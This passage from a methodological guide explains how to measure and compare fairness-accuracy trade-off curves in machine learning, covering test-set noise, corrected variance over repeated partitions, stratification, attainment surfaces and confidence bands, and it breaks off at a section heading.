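The average gaps between groups were nevertheless small. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rates were 14.7% and 12.6%, a difference of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8 across partitions. On 244,107 New York mortgage records, random forests had false negative rates of 10.1% and 9.4% for the two ethnic groups. Cooper and colleagues concluded that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once one accounts for variance, even without a fairness method. Adult was an exception, with a 6.3-point difference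 in false negative rates.

That conclusion is too broad for trade-off curves in general because it concerns only error rates. A model can have equal error rates across groups and still select one group far more often. Cano Córdoba's untreated models, for example, had large demographic parity gaps on both Adult and COMPAS. The error rates above are also averages over many models, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels out, but a user deploys only one model. Still, the experiment gives good reason to distrust a fairness gain measured on one or two trained models.

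### How much the test rows matter

Test-set noise is the easiest part to calculate. If a model selects a share p₁ of the n₁ test people in group 1 and p₀ of the n₀ in group 0, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

The German credit data has 1,000 people, so holding out 30% for testing gives a test set of 300. If 90 of them are from one group and 210 from the other, and the model's true selection rate is 0.7 in both, the standard error of the difference between the two measured selection rates is √(0.21/90 + 0.21/210) ≈ 0.058.

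The model has no true gap, but its plotted gap will almost never be zero, because the absolute value makes the gap positive whichever group comes out ahead by chance. For roughly normal errors, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. Here the average gap is 0.046. Averaging over more partitions doesn't remove this bias, because there are no negative gaps to cancel the positive ones.

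| True gap | Average measured absolute gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.046 |
| 0.02 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 |

The bias compresses the fair end of a trade-off curve, so a method that removes the gap completely appears only 0.003 better than one that leaves a gap of 0.02.

A partial remedy is to average the signed gaps across partitions and take the absolute value only at the end. However, a method that strongly favours group 1 in half of the partitions and group 0 in the other half would have an average gap of zero, although every model it produced was unfair. It is therefore best to report the signed average together with the standard deviation.

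Other metrics can be noisier because they use fewer people. If 70% of each group in the example have a true label of 1, the false positive rates are computed from only 27 and 63 people. If both rates are 0.5, the standard error of their difference is 0.115, twice that of the demographic parity gap. This error also affects the equalized odds gap, which is calculated using the difference in false positive rates.

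Test-set noise hardly matters on very large datasets, such as some census datasets in fairness research that have over a million rows. With a million rows and the same proportions as before, the test set would hold 300,000 people, the standard error would be 0.0018, and a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of about 0.0015. Most of the remaining variation would come from training.

### Experiments that redraw everything

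In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) found that fairness varied a lot between random partitions of the same data, which they believed nobody had reported before. They ran every algorithm on the same ten partitions, with two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. The five datasets ranged from 118 firefighters to 32,561 people in Adult. On Adult, with sex as the group, one algorithm seemed to offer perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much between partitions that they thought it might be a less desirable choice.

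They concluded that fairness methods may be more brittle than people had thought. Their design cannot show how much of the variation came from the methods, because each new partition changes both the training rows and the test rows. For the firefighters, test noise alone could explain much of the variation. With about 39 people in the test set, the gap would have a standard error of 0.16 even if the groups were equal in size and both had selection rates of 0.5. The Adult result is better evidence that the methods are brittle, since each test set had about 10,000 people. Schelter and colleagues later found that tuning reduced the variation, which also suggests that some of it came from training.

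Work from 2026 also finds that the amount of variation depends heavily on the dataset. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, used a nested bootstrap:

1. Draw a sample of the whole dataset with replacement.
2. Split it into a training and a validation set.
3. Resample the training set many times, and fit a model with the same fairness target to each sample.
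4. Measure every model's fairness and accuracy on the validation set.
5. Repeat from the start.

Their simulations used 100 outer samples, with 20 inner samples for linear regression and 50 for logistic regression. They defined unfairness, roughly, as the share of a model's explanatory power that comes from race, sex and age, and varied the target level from 0.01 to 0.5. They applied the approach to the grades of 20,800 law students and to 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS dataset.

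In both datasets, the unfairness of the fitted models varied around the target, sometimes exceeding it, and it varied more for COMPAS. The intervals for the model's coefficients in COMPAS overlapped even between targets of 0.2 and 0.5, while neighbouring targets could be distinguished in the law school data. Many points on a COMPAS trade-off curve may therefore be indistinguishable, and a finer grid would not help separate them. The two datasets also differ in outcome and fairness measure, so size may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

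Panero and colleagues conclude that anyone who must stay under a limit has to aim below it. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the limit is 0.10, aiming for a gap of about 0.05 gives a 95% chance of staying under the limit.

Their procedure resamples before splitting, so copies of the same person can appear in both the training and validation sets, which may make the results look slightly too good. With a 70/30 split, about half of the validation rows would have a copy in the training set. Splitting before resampling, as Cooper and colleagues did, avoids this.

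### Why 100 partitions are not 100 experiments

Two random 70/30 partitions of 1,000 people share, on average, 490 of the 700 people in their training sets and 90 of the 300 in their test sets, so their results are correlated. The usual standard error of an average over J partitions, s/√J, where s is the standard deviation between partitions, assumes independent results and is therefore too small.

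Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, noted that most significance tests ignored the variation due to the choice of training set, and proposed ways to account for it. Let σ² be the variance of a single partition's result over fresh datasets, and ρ the correlation between two partitions of the same dataset. The variance of the average is then

σ²/J + ρσ²(J − 1)/J.

The experimenter doesn't know σ². The observed variance s² is too small, because all the partitions draw on the same people, and on average it equals σ²(1 − ρ). Substituting this gives a variance of s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_test + n_train), which leads to the usual form of the correction:

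variance of the average = s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

For 70/30 partitions, n_test/n_train is 0.43.

| Partitions | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.45 s | 0.79 s | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.32 s | 0.73 s | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.22 s | 0.69 s | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 s | 0.66 s | 6.6 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.65 s | |

Going from 10 partitions to 100 cuts the naive standard error by two thirds but the corrected one by only 9%. When most of the variation is test-set noise, partitioning the same 1,000 people over and over can give only about as much precision as a single test set of 1,000 people. In the earlier example, the standard error of the gap would fall from 0.058 to 0.032 and no further.

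In simulations, Eve and colleagues measured how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of repeated partitions. With 20% of the data for testing, the approximation predicts a limit of 5. Stable algorithms came close to this after 200 partitions, with ridge regression (a regularised linear model) reaching 4.8 and an ensemble of randomised trees 4.9. But a small neural network reached 10, and a model built on random features reached 15. Models trained on different rows make different mistakes about the same person, and averaging cancels some of that noise. The correction is therefore probably too cautious for unstable methods, although these experiments measured prediction error and not fairness gaps.

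The correction can easily change a conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with 50 repeats, each using a tenth of the data for testing, where the average difference is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.040. The naive test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091.

The correction is also easy to apply wrongly. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses ten partitions (J = 10) with a quarter of the data for testing, and multiplies the naive standard error by √(1 + n_test/n_train), or 1.15. The correct factor is √(1 + J × n_test/n_train), or 2.08, so the intervals should be about 80% wider.

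*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased in every case. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) describes the correction as conservative, so a real difference may fail the test. It also points out that, even after correcting for overlap, one fixed dataset is not a sample of organisations. A result from 100 partitions of German credit data still concerns the population behind that dataset, and another bank's customers may differ.

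Another way to combine partitions is to run a separate test on each and take the median p-value. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) recommends rejecting the null hypothesis only if this median is below α/2, where α is the intended error rate. The stricter threshold is valid however strongly the partitions overlap. If the null hypothesis is true, on average at most a share α/2 of the p-values fall below α/2, so the chance that at least half do is at most α. The method also makes it harder to cheat by trying several partitions and reporting the most favourable one.

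### Giving every method the same partitions

All methods should use the same partitions, as they did in the experiments by Friedler and colleagues. Some partitions are harder than others, and a method given easier ones will look better. With shared partitions, the experimenter can subtract one method's result from another's within each partition, which removes most of this effect.

Suppose each method's gap has a standard deviation of 0.058 between partitions, and the two methods' gaps have a correlation of 0.8. The paired difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × 0.058 ≈ 0.037. If the gaps were uncorrelated, it would be 0.082. The partitions are still not independent of each other after pairing, so the corrected standard error is still necessary, where s is now the standard deviation of the differences. For ten 70/30 partitions, the 95% interval for the average difference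 is about ±0.06. Using a hundred partitions would narrow it to ±0.05, while using ten partitions of a dataset ten times as large would narrow it to about ±0.02.

A changed library version or a dropped row can silently alter a partition, so the pairing is worth checking. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a comparison of image models for diagnosing brain disease, verified for every partition that all models had the same test slides.

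Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, ran eight fairness methods on 44 tasks from five datasets, with 20 random 70/30 partitions per method and task. To decide whether a method changed a group's selection rate, they compared the 20 results with the method to the 20 without it using the unpaired Mann–Whitney test, which treats all 40 as independent. Ignoring the data shared between partitions makes differences look too certain, while ignoring any pairing between the two sets of results makes real differences harder to detect. An individual test could therefore report a false difference or miss a real one.

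The selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 164 of 256 comparisons and fell significantly in 8, a pattern too one-sided to be an artifact of the significance test. But the comparisons share five datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 256 separate experiments would.

### Stratifying by group and label

In a purely random partition, the number of people from a small group who land in the test set varies by chance. Stratification prevents this. The experimenter sorts people into cells by group and true label, shuffles each cell, and divides every cell in the same proportion.

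Stratifying helps little when groups are large. If 300 of 1,000 people belong to the minority, a random 30% test set will usually contain between 77 and 103 of them, and the standard error of the gap barely changes. For rare combinations, stratifying can determine whether the metric is defined. If only five people in the dataset are in the minority group and have a true label of 1, a random 30% test set will contain none of them about 17% of the time, leaving the equal opportunity gap undefined. Panero and colleagues stratified COMPAS by race and sex together because the smallest combinations had just two people. A rate measured on so few people is nearly meaningless however the experimenter divides them.

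Eve and colleagues found that stratifying by class made almost no difference to three image networks on balanced data, but halved the variance of accuracy for a fourth network that often predicted the same class for every example. Some fairness methods produce such classifiers at their strongest settings, so stratification may help most at the fair end of the curve. There is little reason to leave it out, since it takes no extra computing time.

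Related rows should also stay on the same side of the partition. *WIDER-FAIR* keeps all faces from one photograph together, and the same precaution applies to one customer's loans or one patient's visits.

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues against random test sets because they tend to share the bias of the training data. It proposes propensity score matching, which builds a test set from people in different groups who have similar characteristics. The gap between groups on this test set is useful for describing how the model treats comparable people, but it no longer estimates the gap in the population where the model will be used.

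### Must tuning be repeated in every partition?

Tuning should be repeated for each partition if the goal is to compare methods as people use them. Eve and colleagues treat the hyperparameter search, early stopping and the choice of a saved version as parts of the learning procedure. All of these must use only data from people outside that partition's test set.

Tuning once and reusing the settings breaks this rule. Suppose an experimenter tunes on the 70% of people outside the first test set and then draws nine more partitions. On average, 70% of the people in each later test set were also in the tuning data. The results on these later test sets are therefore too favourable, by an amount that may differ between methods. The spread between partitions also omits the variation due to tuning, so a method that is hard to tune looks more stable than it is.

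Repeating the earlier search of 500 training runs on ten partitions takes 5,000 runs. If that is too many, the experimenter can set aside some people for tuning alone, for example 200 out of 1,000, and draw all the partitions from the other 800. The people in the test sets then have no influence on the settings. The conclusion applies only to those settings, however. The smaller dataset also makes every estimate noisier, so this works better with 50,000 people than with 1,000.

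### Choosing the number

Recent studies differ widely. Two of those in the table are about fairness, and the others compare prediction methods in different fields. One of these others, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), is about choosing a small set of tests to predict how AI models will do on the rest.

| Study | Repeats | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *WIDER-FAIR* | 3 | training run |
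| *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* | 10 | partition |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | partition |
| *Submodular Benchmark Selection* | 50 | partition |
| *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* | 100 | partition |

For 70/30 partitions, the corrected standard error is 11% above its limit with 10 partitions and 6% above it with 20. That makes 10 a sensible minimum and 20 a good choice when training is fast. More can be worthwhile for unstable methods, and Eve and colleagues offer a way to tell after three to five partitions. The experimenter takes the people who were in two test sets and calculates how strongly the two models' errors on them correlate. Multiplying this correlation by the test share gives a redundancy ω, and J partitions are then worth roughly

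J / (1 + (J − 1)ω)

times as much test data as one.

| Correlation of errors | ω with 30% for testing | 10 partitions | 20 partitions | 100 partitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 |

There is little reason to use more than 10 partitions in the first row, but 20 or more still help in the second. The formula requires a measure to which each person contributes separately, such as accuracy. The signed demographic parity gap is a difference between two averages over people, so the same idea should apply, but Eve and colleagues did not test it on fairness gaps.

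Repeated partitions can also reveal failures that a single one can miss. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models to predict the ratings of reviews, BERT had a slightly higher average score, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most single partitions. XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn and scored very badly, which lowered its average. Using a single partition ranked the two correctly by average score in 24% of trials, and using 20 partitions did so in 56%. A fairness method that sometimes fails this way would be as easy to misjudge, so a paper should show the individual results as well as the average.

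With a very large dataset, the experimenter can avoid overlap by dividing the data into separate parts and partitioning each one. For instance, *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) illustrates the effect of a fairness penalty on three distinct subsamples of census employment data. If the subsamples have no people in common, their results are independent and the ordinary standard error is correct. Each model then trains on less data, so the curves show how the methods perform at the smaller size.

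## How should curves from several partitions be combined and drawn?

The best way to combine curves depends on how people will choose the fairness strength. If they will copy a published value, the experimenter should average the results at each strength. If they will tune the strength on their own data to reach a target gap, the experimenter should also tune it separately in each partition and average the results at each target.

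Plotting the curves from all partitions without combining them is rarely enough. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language model designs, warns that overlaying frontiers from several runs does not properly show how they vary. The main alternatives suit different questions.

| What the experimenter does | What the result estimates | Which methods it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averages accuracy and gap at each strength | the average outcome for a user who fixes the strength in advance | those whose strength has the same effect in every partition |
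| Averages accuracy at each gap | the accuracy available to a user with a fairness limit | those that miss the limit in hard partitions, if the experimenter drops the misses |
| Averages the gap at each accuracy | the gap available to a user with an accuracy requirement | those that miss the requirement in hard partitions, if the experimenter drops the misses |
| Pools all points into one frontier | the best result in any partition | those with variable results or many points |
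| Draws an attainment surface | what the method reaches in a given share of partitions | those with a dense grid |

### The precedent of ROC curves

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the decision threshold varies. The threshold corresponds to the fairness strength. *On Averaging ROC Curves* (Hogan and Adams, 2023) compares the usual solutions. Threshold averaging fixes a threshold and averages both rates across datasets. Vertical averaging fixes a false positive rate and averages the true positive rates, so each dataset may need a different threshold. Pooling merges the scores from all datasets and draws one curve, which gives large datasets more weight.

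Hogan and Adams argue that the choice of averaging method should depend on how the classifier will be deployed. Threshold averaging suits a classifier that will use one threshold everywhere. Otherwise, the analyst should hold constant the rate at which the reader wants to compare curves. In practice, tutorials differ. One for the R package ROCR uses threshold averaging to combine cross-validation results, while one for the Python package scikit-learn uses vertical averaging.

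The choice between vertical and threshold averaging can change which classifier looks better. In a simulation with 100 datasets, Hogan and Adams made a second classifier by adding a random shift to all of the first one's scores, with a new shift for each dataset. The shift doesn't affect how well the scores separate positives from negatives within a dataset, so the two classifiers had similar vertical averages, but their threshold averages differed. They then made a third classifier that separated the classes better in about half of the datasets. Its vertical average was clearly better than the first classifier's, but its threshold average was about the same.

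### When one strength gives different gaps

Suppose all of a method's models lie on the curve accuracy = 0.85 − 8(0.1 − gap)², for gaps up to 0.10. One fairness strength gives a gap of 0.02 in the first partition and 0.10 in the second.

| | Gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First partition | 0.02 | 0.799 |
| Second partition | 0.10 | 0.850 |
| Average of the two | 0.06 | 0.824 |
| Curve at the average gap | 0.06 | 0.837 |

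The average point is 1.3 percentage points below the curve, although both models are on it. For this curve, the shortfall always equals 8 times the gap's variance across partitions, which here is 8 × 0.04² = 0.0128. If the standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the shortfall would be 0.0008.

A user who copies the strength from a paper does face this loss. They can't tell which gap they will get, and across many such users the average accuracy is 0.824 at an average gap of 0.06. The penalty is fair for them, and even lenient, because a user who needed a gap of 0.06 would find 0.10 unacceptable. But a user who tunes the strength on validation data can reach a gap near 0.06 in either partition, with an accuracy near 0.837. The penalty is unfair for that user, because instability adds training runs but doesn't lower accuracy. Most careful users will tune, but some can't because retraining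 takes too long or they have no group labels.

In their 2024 benchmark, Defrance and colleagues averaged results at each strength over five seeds, each with a new split. At the tightest limit on demographic parity between two groups, the method Exponentiated Gradient had an average accuracy of 49.6% with a standard error of 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points at the looser limits. The larger error implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs, so the average may not resemble any of the five models.

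Comparing at a fixed gap avoids the penalty for an unstable strength but introduces another, because the gap measured on the test set is noisy. Suppose measured gaps are 0.03 too high in the first partition and 0.03 too low in the second. Models with a measured gap of 0.05 then have true gaps of 0.02 and 0.08, and accuracies of 0.799 and 0.847. Their average accuracy is 0.823, but the true curve reaches 0.830 at a gap of 0.05. Averaging at each strength would give the correct point here, because the two errors cancel.

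The experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing models on validation data. In each partition, they pick the most accurate model whose validation gap meets each target, such as 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They then measure its accuracy and gap on the test set and average both over the partitions. Noise in the validation gap still affects which model they pick, but a real user faces that noise too. This procedure is the best default for comparing methods that people will tune.

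### Fixed gaps and fixed accuracies

Averaging accuracy at a fixed gap and averaging the gap at a fixed accuracy can produce different curves from the same data. Suppose one partition has the curve from the example, and a harder one has accuracy 0.02 lower at every gap. At a gap of 0.06, the average accuracy is 0.827. At an accuracy of 0.827, the two curves have gaps of 0.047 and 0.081, which average 0.064 rather than 0.06. The difference is small here but grows as the partitions differ more. A lender with a legal limit on the gap should fix the gap, while a hospital that can't accept more diagnostic errors should fix the accuracy.

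Missing values are a bigger problem. The harder partition never gets above an accuracy of 0.83, so it has no gap to report at 0.84. Leaving it out would make the method look better by counting only the easy partition. Taufiq and colleagues define the best achievable curve so that an unattainable accuracy has a gap of 1, but a single 1 would dominate an average. A better summary is the median gap, reported with the share of partitions in which the method reached the target.

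### Attainment surfaces

Attainment surfaces do both. They come from multi-objective optimisation, where researchers run a search algorithm several times and get a different frontier each time. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, defines them through the share of runs that reach a given point. For S partitions with frontiers F₁ to F_S, the share for a point y is

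α(y) = (1/S) × the number of frontiers with a model at least as good as y on both measures.

The 50% attainment surface is the edge of the region where α(y) is at least 0.5. To find its height at a gap of 0.05, the experimenter sorts the best accuracies each partition achieves within that gap. Suppose four of five partitions reach accuracies of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80, and the fifth has no model with a gap of 0.05 or less. The height is then 0.82, the highest accuracy that at least half of the five partitions reach.

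| Reached in at least | Accuracy at a gap of 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 partitions | 0.84 |
| 3 of 5 partitions | 0.82 |
| 4 of 5 partitions | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 partitions | none |

Averaging only the four successful partitions would give 0.8225 and hide the failure. The median surface includes the failed partition and is still defined. Taking the median accuracy at each gap also gives the same surface as taking the median gap at each accuracy. If test noise shifts whole curves towards larger or smaller gaps equally often, the median stays close to the true curve, because about half the partitions fall on each side of it.

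Pooling the points from all partitions and taking their frontier gives the surface reached in at least one partition, which is too optimistic. If ten partitions shift a curve's accuracy up or down independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest curve is on average 0.015 above the true one. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it is 0.031 above. Pooling therefore favors unstable methods, and the results look better as more partitions are added. Pooling ROC curves is different because it merges the scores before drawing the curve.

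*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) suggests treating the 25% and 75% surfaces as quartiles and the region between them as a kind of interquartile range. Watanabe's software, now available through OptunaHub, shades this region and draws the 50% surface as a line. The shading can be narrow at one end of the curve and wide at the other, a difference that a single hypervolume would not show.

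Attainment surfaces have two drawbacks in fairness experiments. First, they don't interpolate, so a sparse grid lowers them. With only the one strength from the earlier example, the surface reached in both partitions has its corner at a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.799, the worse of the two partitions' values on each measure. The methods being compared therefore need equally dense grids. Second, a point on the median surface may not correspond to any single fairness strength, so a reader can't look up the setting that produced it.

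### When a line may join two points

A straight line between two models on a plot implies that a user could have any combination along it. Randomising between the models, as in the earlier example with models P and R, makes this true for some measures. Suppose a deployer uses model 1 for each person with probability q and model 2 otherwise. The expected accuracy is q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. Each group's selection rate averages in the same way, and so does the signed difference s between the groups. The gap is therefore

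|q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₂| ≤ q × |s₁| + (1 − q) × |s₂|.

If two models have accuracies of 0.84 and 0.81 and gaps of 0.14 and 0.08, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an accuracy of 0.825. The gap is 0.11 if both models favour the same group and 0.03 if they favour different groups. Randomizing can therefore reach the straight line between the two models, and sometimes gives a smaller gap than the line shows. The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity and equalized odds.

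In the two-partition example, the average point lies on the straight line between the two models. Someone who uses the same strength gets one model or the other by chance, even though nobody chose to randomise.

The rule fails for the relative deviation that Defrance and colleagues use. Suppose model 1 selects 20% of both groups, so its deviation is 0, and model 2 selects 40% of one group and 80% of the other. With groups of equal size, model 2's deviation is 0.33. Choosing between the models with a fair coin gives selection rates of 30% and 50% and a deviation of 0.25, which is above the two models' average of 0.17.

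AUROC does not average this way either. Suppose model 1 gives every negative case a score of 0.1 and every positive case 0.2, while model 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.9. Both models have an AUROC of 1. If a coin flip determines which model scores each person, a quarter of the positive-negative pairs will have a positive case scored 0.2 and a negative case scored 0.8. Those pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

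Some deployers will reject randomised decisions because two identical applicants could get different results. The plot should then use steps, where the height at each gap is the highest accuracy of any model with that gap or a smaller one. Smooth curves through the points are harder to justify because they can show higher accuracy than a user could obtain.

### Error bars, ellipses and bands

Error bars show the uncertainty in accuracy and in the gap separately, but the two often vary together. Defrance and colleagues instead drew confidence ellipses, using the covariance of the two averages. In the two-partition example, the larger gap comes with the higher accuracy, so the ellipse tilts and stretches along the trade-off curve. Both error bars would be long even though there is little doubt about where the curve is. An ellipse that stretches only along the gap axis suggests noise in measuring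 the gap.

Their ellipses cover one standard deviation. In two dimensions, with normal errors, such an ellipse contains the true pair of values only 39% of the time, compared with the usual 68% in one dimension. A 95% ellipse is about 2.4 times as wide if the covariance is known, and about 5 times as wide if it is estimated from five independent runs. It has to be wider still if the partitions overlap. Readers can easily mistake a gap between two of the smaller ellipses for a significant difference.

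A confidence band is meant to contain a whole curve, and experimenters often make it too narrow. In *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (2004), Macskassy and Provost tested several ways of building bands on Covertype, a standard machine learning dataset. Joining the ends of 95% intervals for individual points produced bands that were too narrow, because a curve can leave the band at any point along it. With ten independent points, all ten would fall inside their intervals only about 60% of the time. Neighbouring points on a real curve are correlated, so the actual rate is higher, but still below 95%.

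Two other approaches came close to the intended coverage in most cases. One of them, the fixed-width band, moves the whole curve by the same distance in both directions and uses the bootstrap to set the distance. An experimenter can adapt this to a trade-off curve as follows:

1. Resample the test people with replacement, for example 1,000 times.
2. Redraw the curve for each resample from the same trained models.
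3. Record the largest difference in accuracy between the redrawn curve and the original.
4. Set the half-width of the band to the value that 95% of these differences stay below.

This band covers only test-set noise, and including variation from training requires retraining the models. It also differs from the shaded region between attainment surfaces, which shows how much results vary across partitions and does not shrink towards zero as partitions are added. A caption should state which of these the shading shows.

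### Training one model for the whole curve

Taufiq and colleagues (2024) trained a single network that takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, which makes it much faster to recompute the curve for each partition. They also used the network to calculate confidence intervals around the best achievable trade-off.

The method adapts the technique You Only Train Once. Small side networks turn the penalty weight λ into a multiplier and an offset for the main network's features. Each training batch uses a new λ, drawn on a logarithmic scale between 0.000001 and 10, so the network learns to minimise the penalised loss across that range. In theory, a large enough network does as well as separately trained models. Training took about 105 minutes on average, compared with about 67 hours for 40 separate models.

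The intervals use calibration data held out from training. For the upper limit, Taufiq and colleagues calculate a lower bound L on the model's accuracy and an upper bound U on its gap, each with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. When they do, the best achievable gap at accuracy L is at most U, because this model already has an accuracy of at least L and a gap of at most U. The limit is valid even if the network is poorly trained, but it is then loose. One way to get L is Hoeffding's inequality, which for 2,000 people puts it √(ln(40)/4,000) ≈ 0.030 below the measured accuracy.

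The lower limit is harder to set because another model in the class might have a smaller gap at the same accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance, Δ. Since Δ is unknown, they train a few separate models, usually two, and set Δ to the largest amount by which any of them beats the network's curve. This moved the lower limit in only 2 of their 12 main experiments. They prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow, assuming the best curve has no sudden jumps and the model class is not too complex. But the proof applies to a model that exactly minimises the training gap at a given accuracy, and gradient training on a smooth penalty may not find it.

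In their COMPAS figure, two curves from a single model both fall inside the interval, although one looked worse than the other on its test draw. A third curve, from a network that stopped training after 20 passes through the data, lies above the interval. A reader using the interval would correctly attribute the difference between the first two curves to chance and detect the undertrained network.

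Taufiq and colleagues then tested existing methods on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw (a set of online comments), using three fairness metrics. The table gives the share of each method's models whose gap exceeds the upper limit. The last column also accounts for uncertainty in measuring those models.

| Method | Above the interval | After allowing for its own uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial debiasing | 45% | 20% |
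| Randomised thresholds (postprocessing) | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| KDE-fair (a density-based penalty) | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with the network's own penalty | 2% | 2% |

The share for adversarial debiasing falls by more than half, although Taufiq and colleagues call the two sets of results similar. The shares also depend on the dataset. All of the adversarial models were above the interval on Adult with demographic parity, but none were on COMPAS with any metric. Calibration used a tenth of each dataset, which was about 4,900 people for Adult and about 600 for COMPAS. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so the absence of models above the interval on COMPAS is weak evidence that adversarial debiasing works well there.

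The lower limit has less support. All the intervals contained the best curve on synthetic data where that curve was known, but the data had only one feature. In the main results, at most 3% of any method's models fell below the interval. But in one row of a table for COMPAS, using equalized odds and bootstrap intervals, 80% of the separately trained models fell below it, and adding two or five models to estimate Δ did not change that percentage. Unless that row is a misprint, the lower limit failed there.

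The guarantee also applies to only one point at a time. An experimenter who joins the limits into a band and checks 40 models against it has the problem that Macskassy and Provost found with ROC curves. The guarantee assumes that the calibration people come from the same population as future users, and that the experimenter didn't pick λ by looking at their results. Calibration also normally needs group labels, but Taufiq and colleagues tried a version with only 50 labelled people and at least 2,000 whose group a model had predicted. Treating the predicted groups as correct gave misleading intervals when the model was less than 90% accurate. They therefore used the labelled people to correct for the model's errors, which made the intervals wider but more reliable.

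Repeated partitions are still needed when a single network produces the whole curve for a dataset. The curve is smooth because every point shares the same training run and the same test people, so an unlucky training run or test sample can shift the whole curve. Experimenters can use the saved computing time to train one such network in each partition and combine the curves.

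## Which method is better when the curves cross?

When two trade-off curves cross, one method is more accurate at small fairness gaps and the other at larger ones, so neither is better for every user. If users share a limit on the gap, the experimenter should compare the methods at that limit. If their limits differ, a score for the whole curve can help, but the winner may depend on how the experimenter defines the score.

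The comparison is easy when one curve dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as high at every gap and higher at some. *Fairness vs Performance* reports an example on the Adult data, where setting thresholds on the probabilities from a logistic regression gave a frontier that clearly dominated the one from PF-SMG, an inprocessing algorithm that searches for many trade-offs at once. Such a result needs no further scoring, but it should be checked in case it is an artefact.

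Suppose instead that method A produces one model, with a gap of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.80, and method B produces one with a gap of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.85. A's model is fairer and B's is more accurate, so neither dominates. Real methods produce more models, but even this simple example shows how easily the method that ranks higher can change.

### Picking one model per method

Many papers compare methods by picking one model from each curve. Picking the most accurate model usually selects one trained with little or no weight on fairness, so the comparison hardly tests the fairness methods. Picking the model with the smallest fairness gap can select one with poor accuracy, because a classifier that gives everyone the same decision has no gap.

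A common compromise is to pick the fairest model that is still accurate enough. In 2018, Donini and colleagues shortlisted the configurations with nearly the best accuracy and chose the one with the smallest fairness gap. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) requires at least 95% of the untreated model's accuracy, and Shi and colleagues later used the same threshold.

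A percentage limit can be looser than it sounds. If 90% of people have the same true label and the untreated model has an accuracy of 92%, requiring 95% of that accuracy sets the limit at 87.4%. A classifier that gives everyone the more common label then qualifies, with an accuracy of 90% and no gap between groups. Requiring a share of the untreated model's improvement over that classifier is safer. Keeping half of the improvement would set the limit at 91%.

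When none of a method's models met the accuracy limit, Shi and colleagues used its most accurate one. On their bank marketing data, seven of the nine competing fairness methods were more than 13 points below the limit, so the results for those seven almost certainly come from this fallback. The table for that dataset therefore compares the most accurate models of some methods with the fairest acceptable models of others, and it would have been clearer to leave the cells empty for methods with no acceptable model.

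Another rule picks the model closest to an ideal point, such as an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0. For a model with accuracy a and gap g, the distance is

√((1 − a)² + g²).

This gives distances of 0.201 for A and 0.212 for B, so A is slightly better. If accuracy counts 1.2 times as much, the distances become 0.241 and 0.234, and B is better. No experiment can show which weight is right, because that depends on how much a user values accuracy.

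The choice of ideal point can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.72 and no gap, and another has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.10. Both are 0.10 away from an ideal point with an accuracy of 0.82 and no gap. If the ideal accuracy is 1 instead, the distances are 0.28 and 0.21, so the more accurate model is closer.

### Four methods under seven rules

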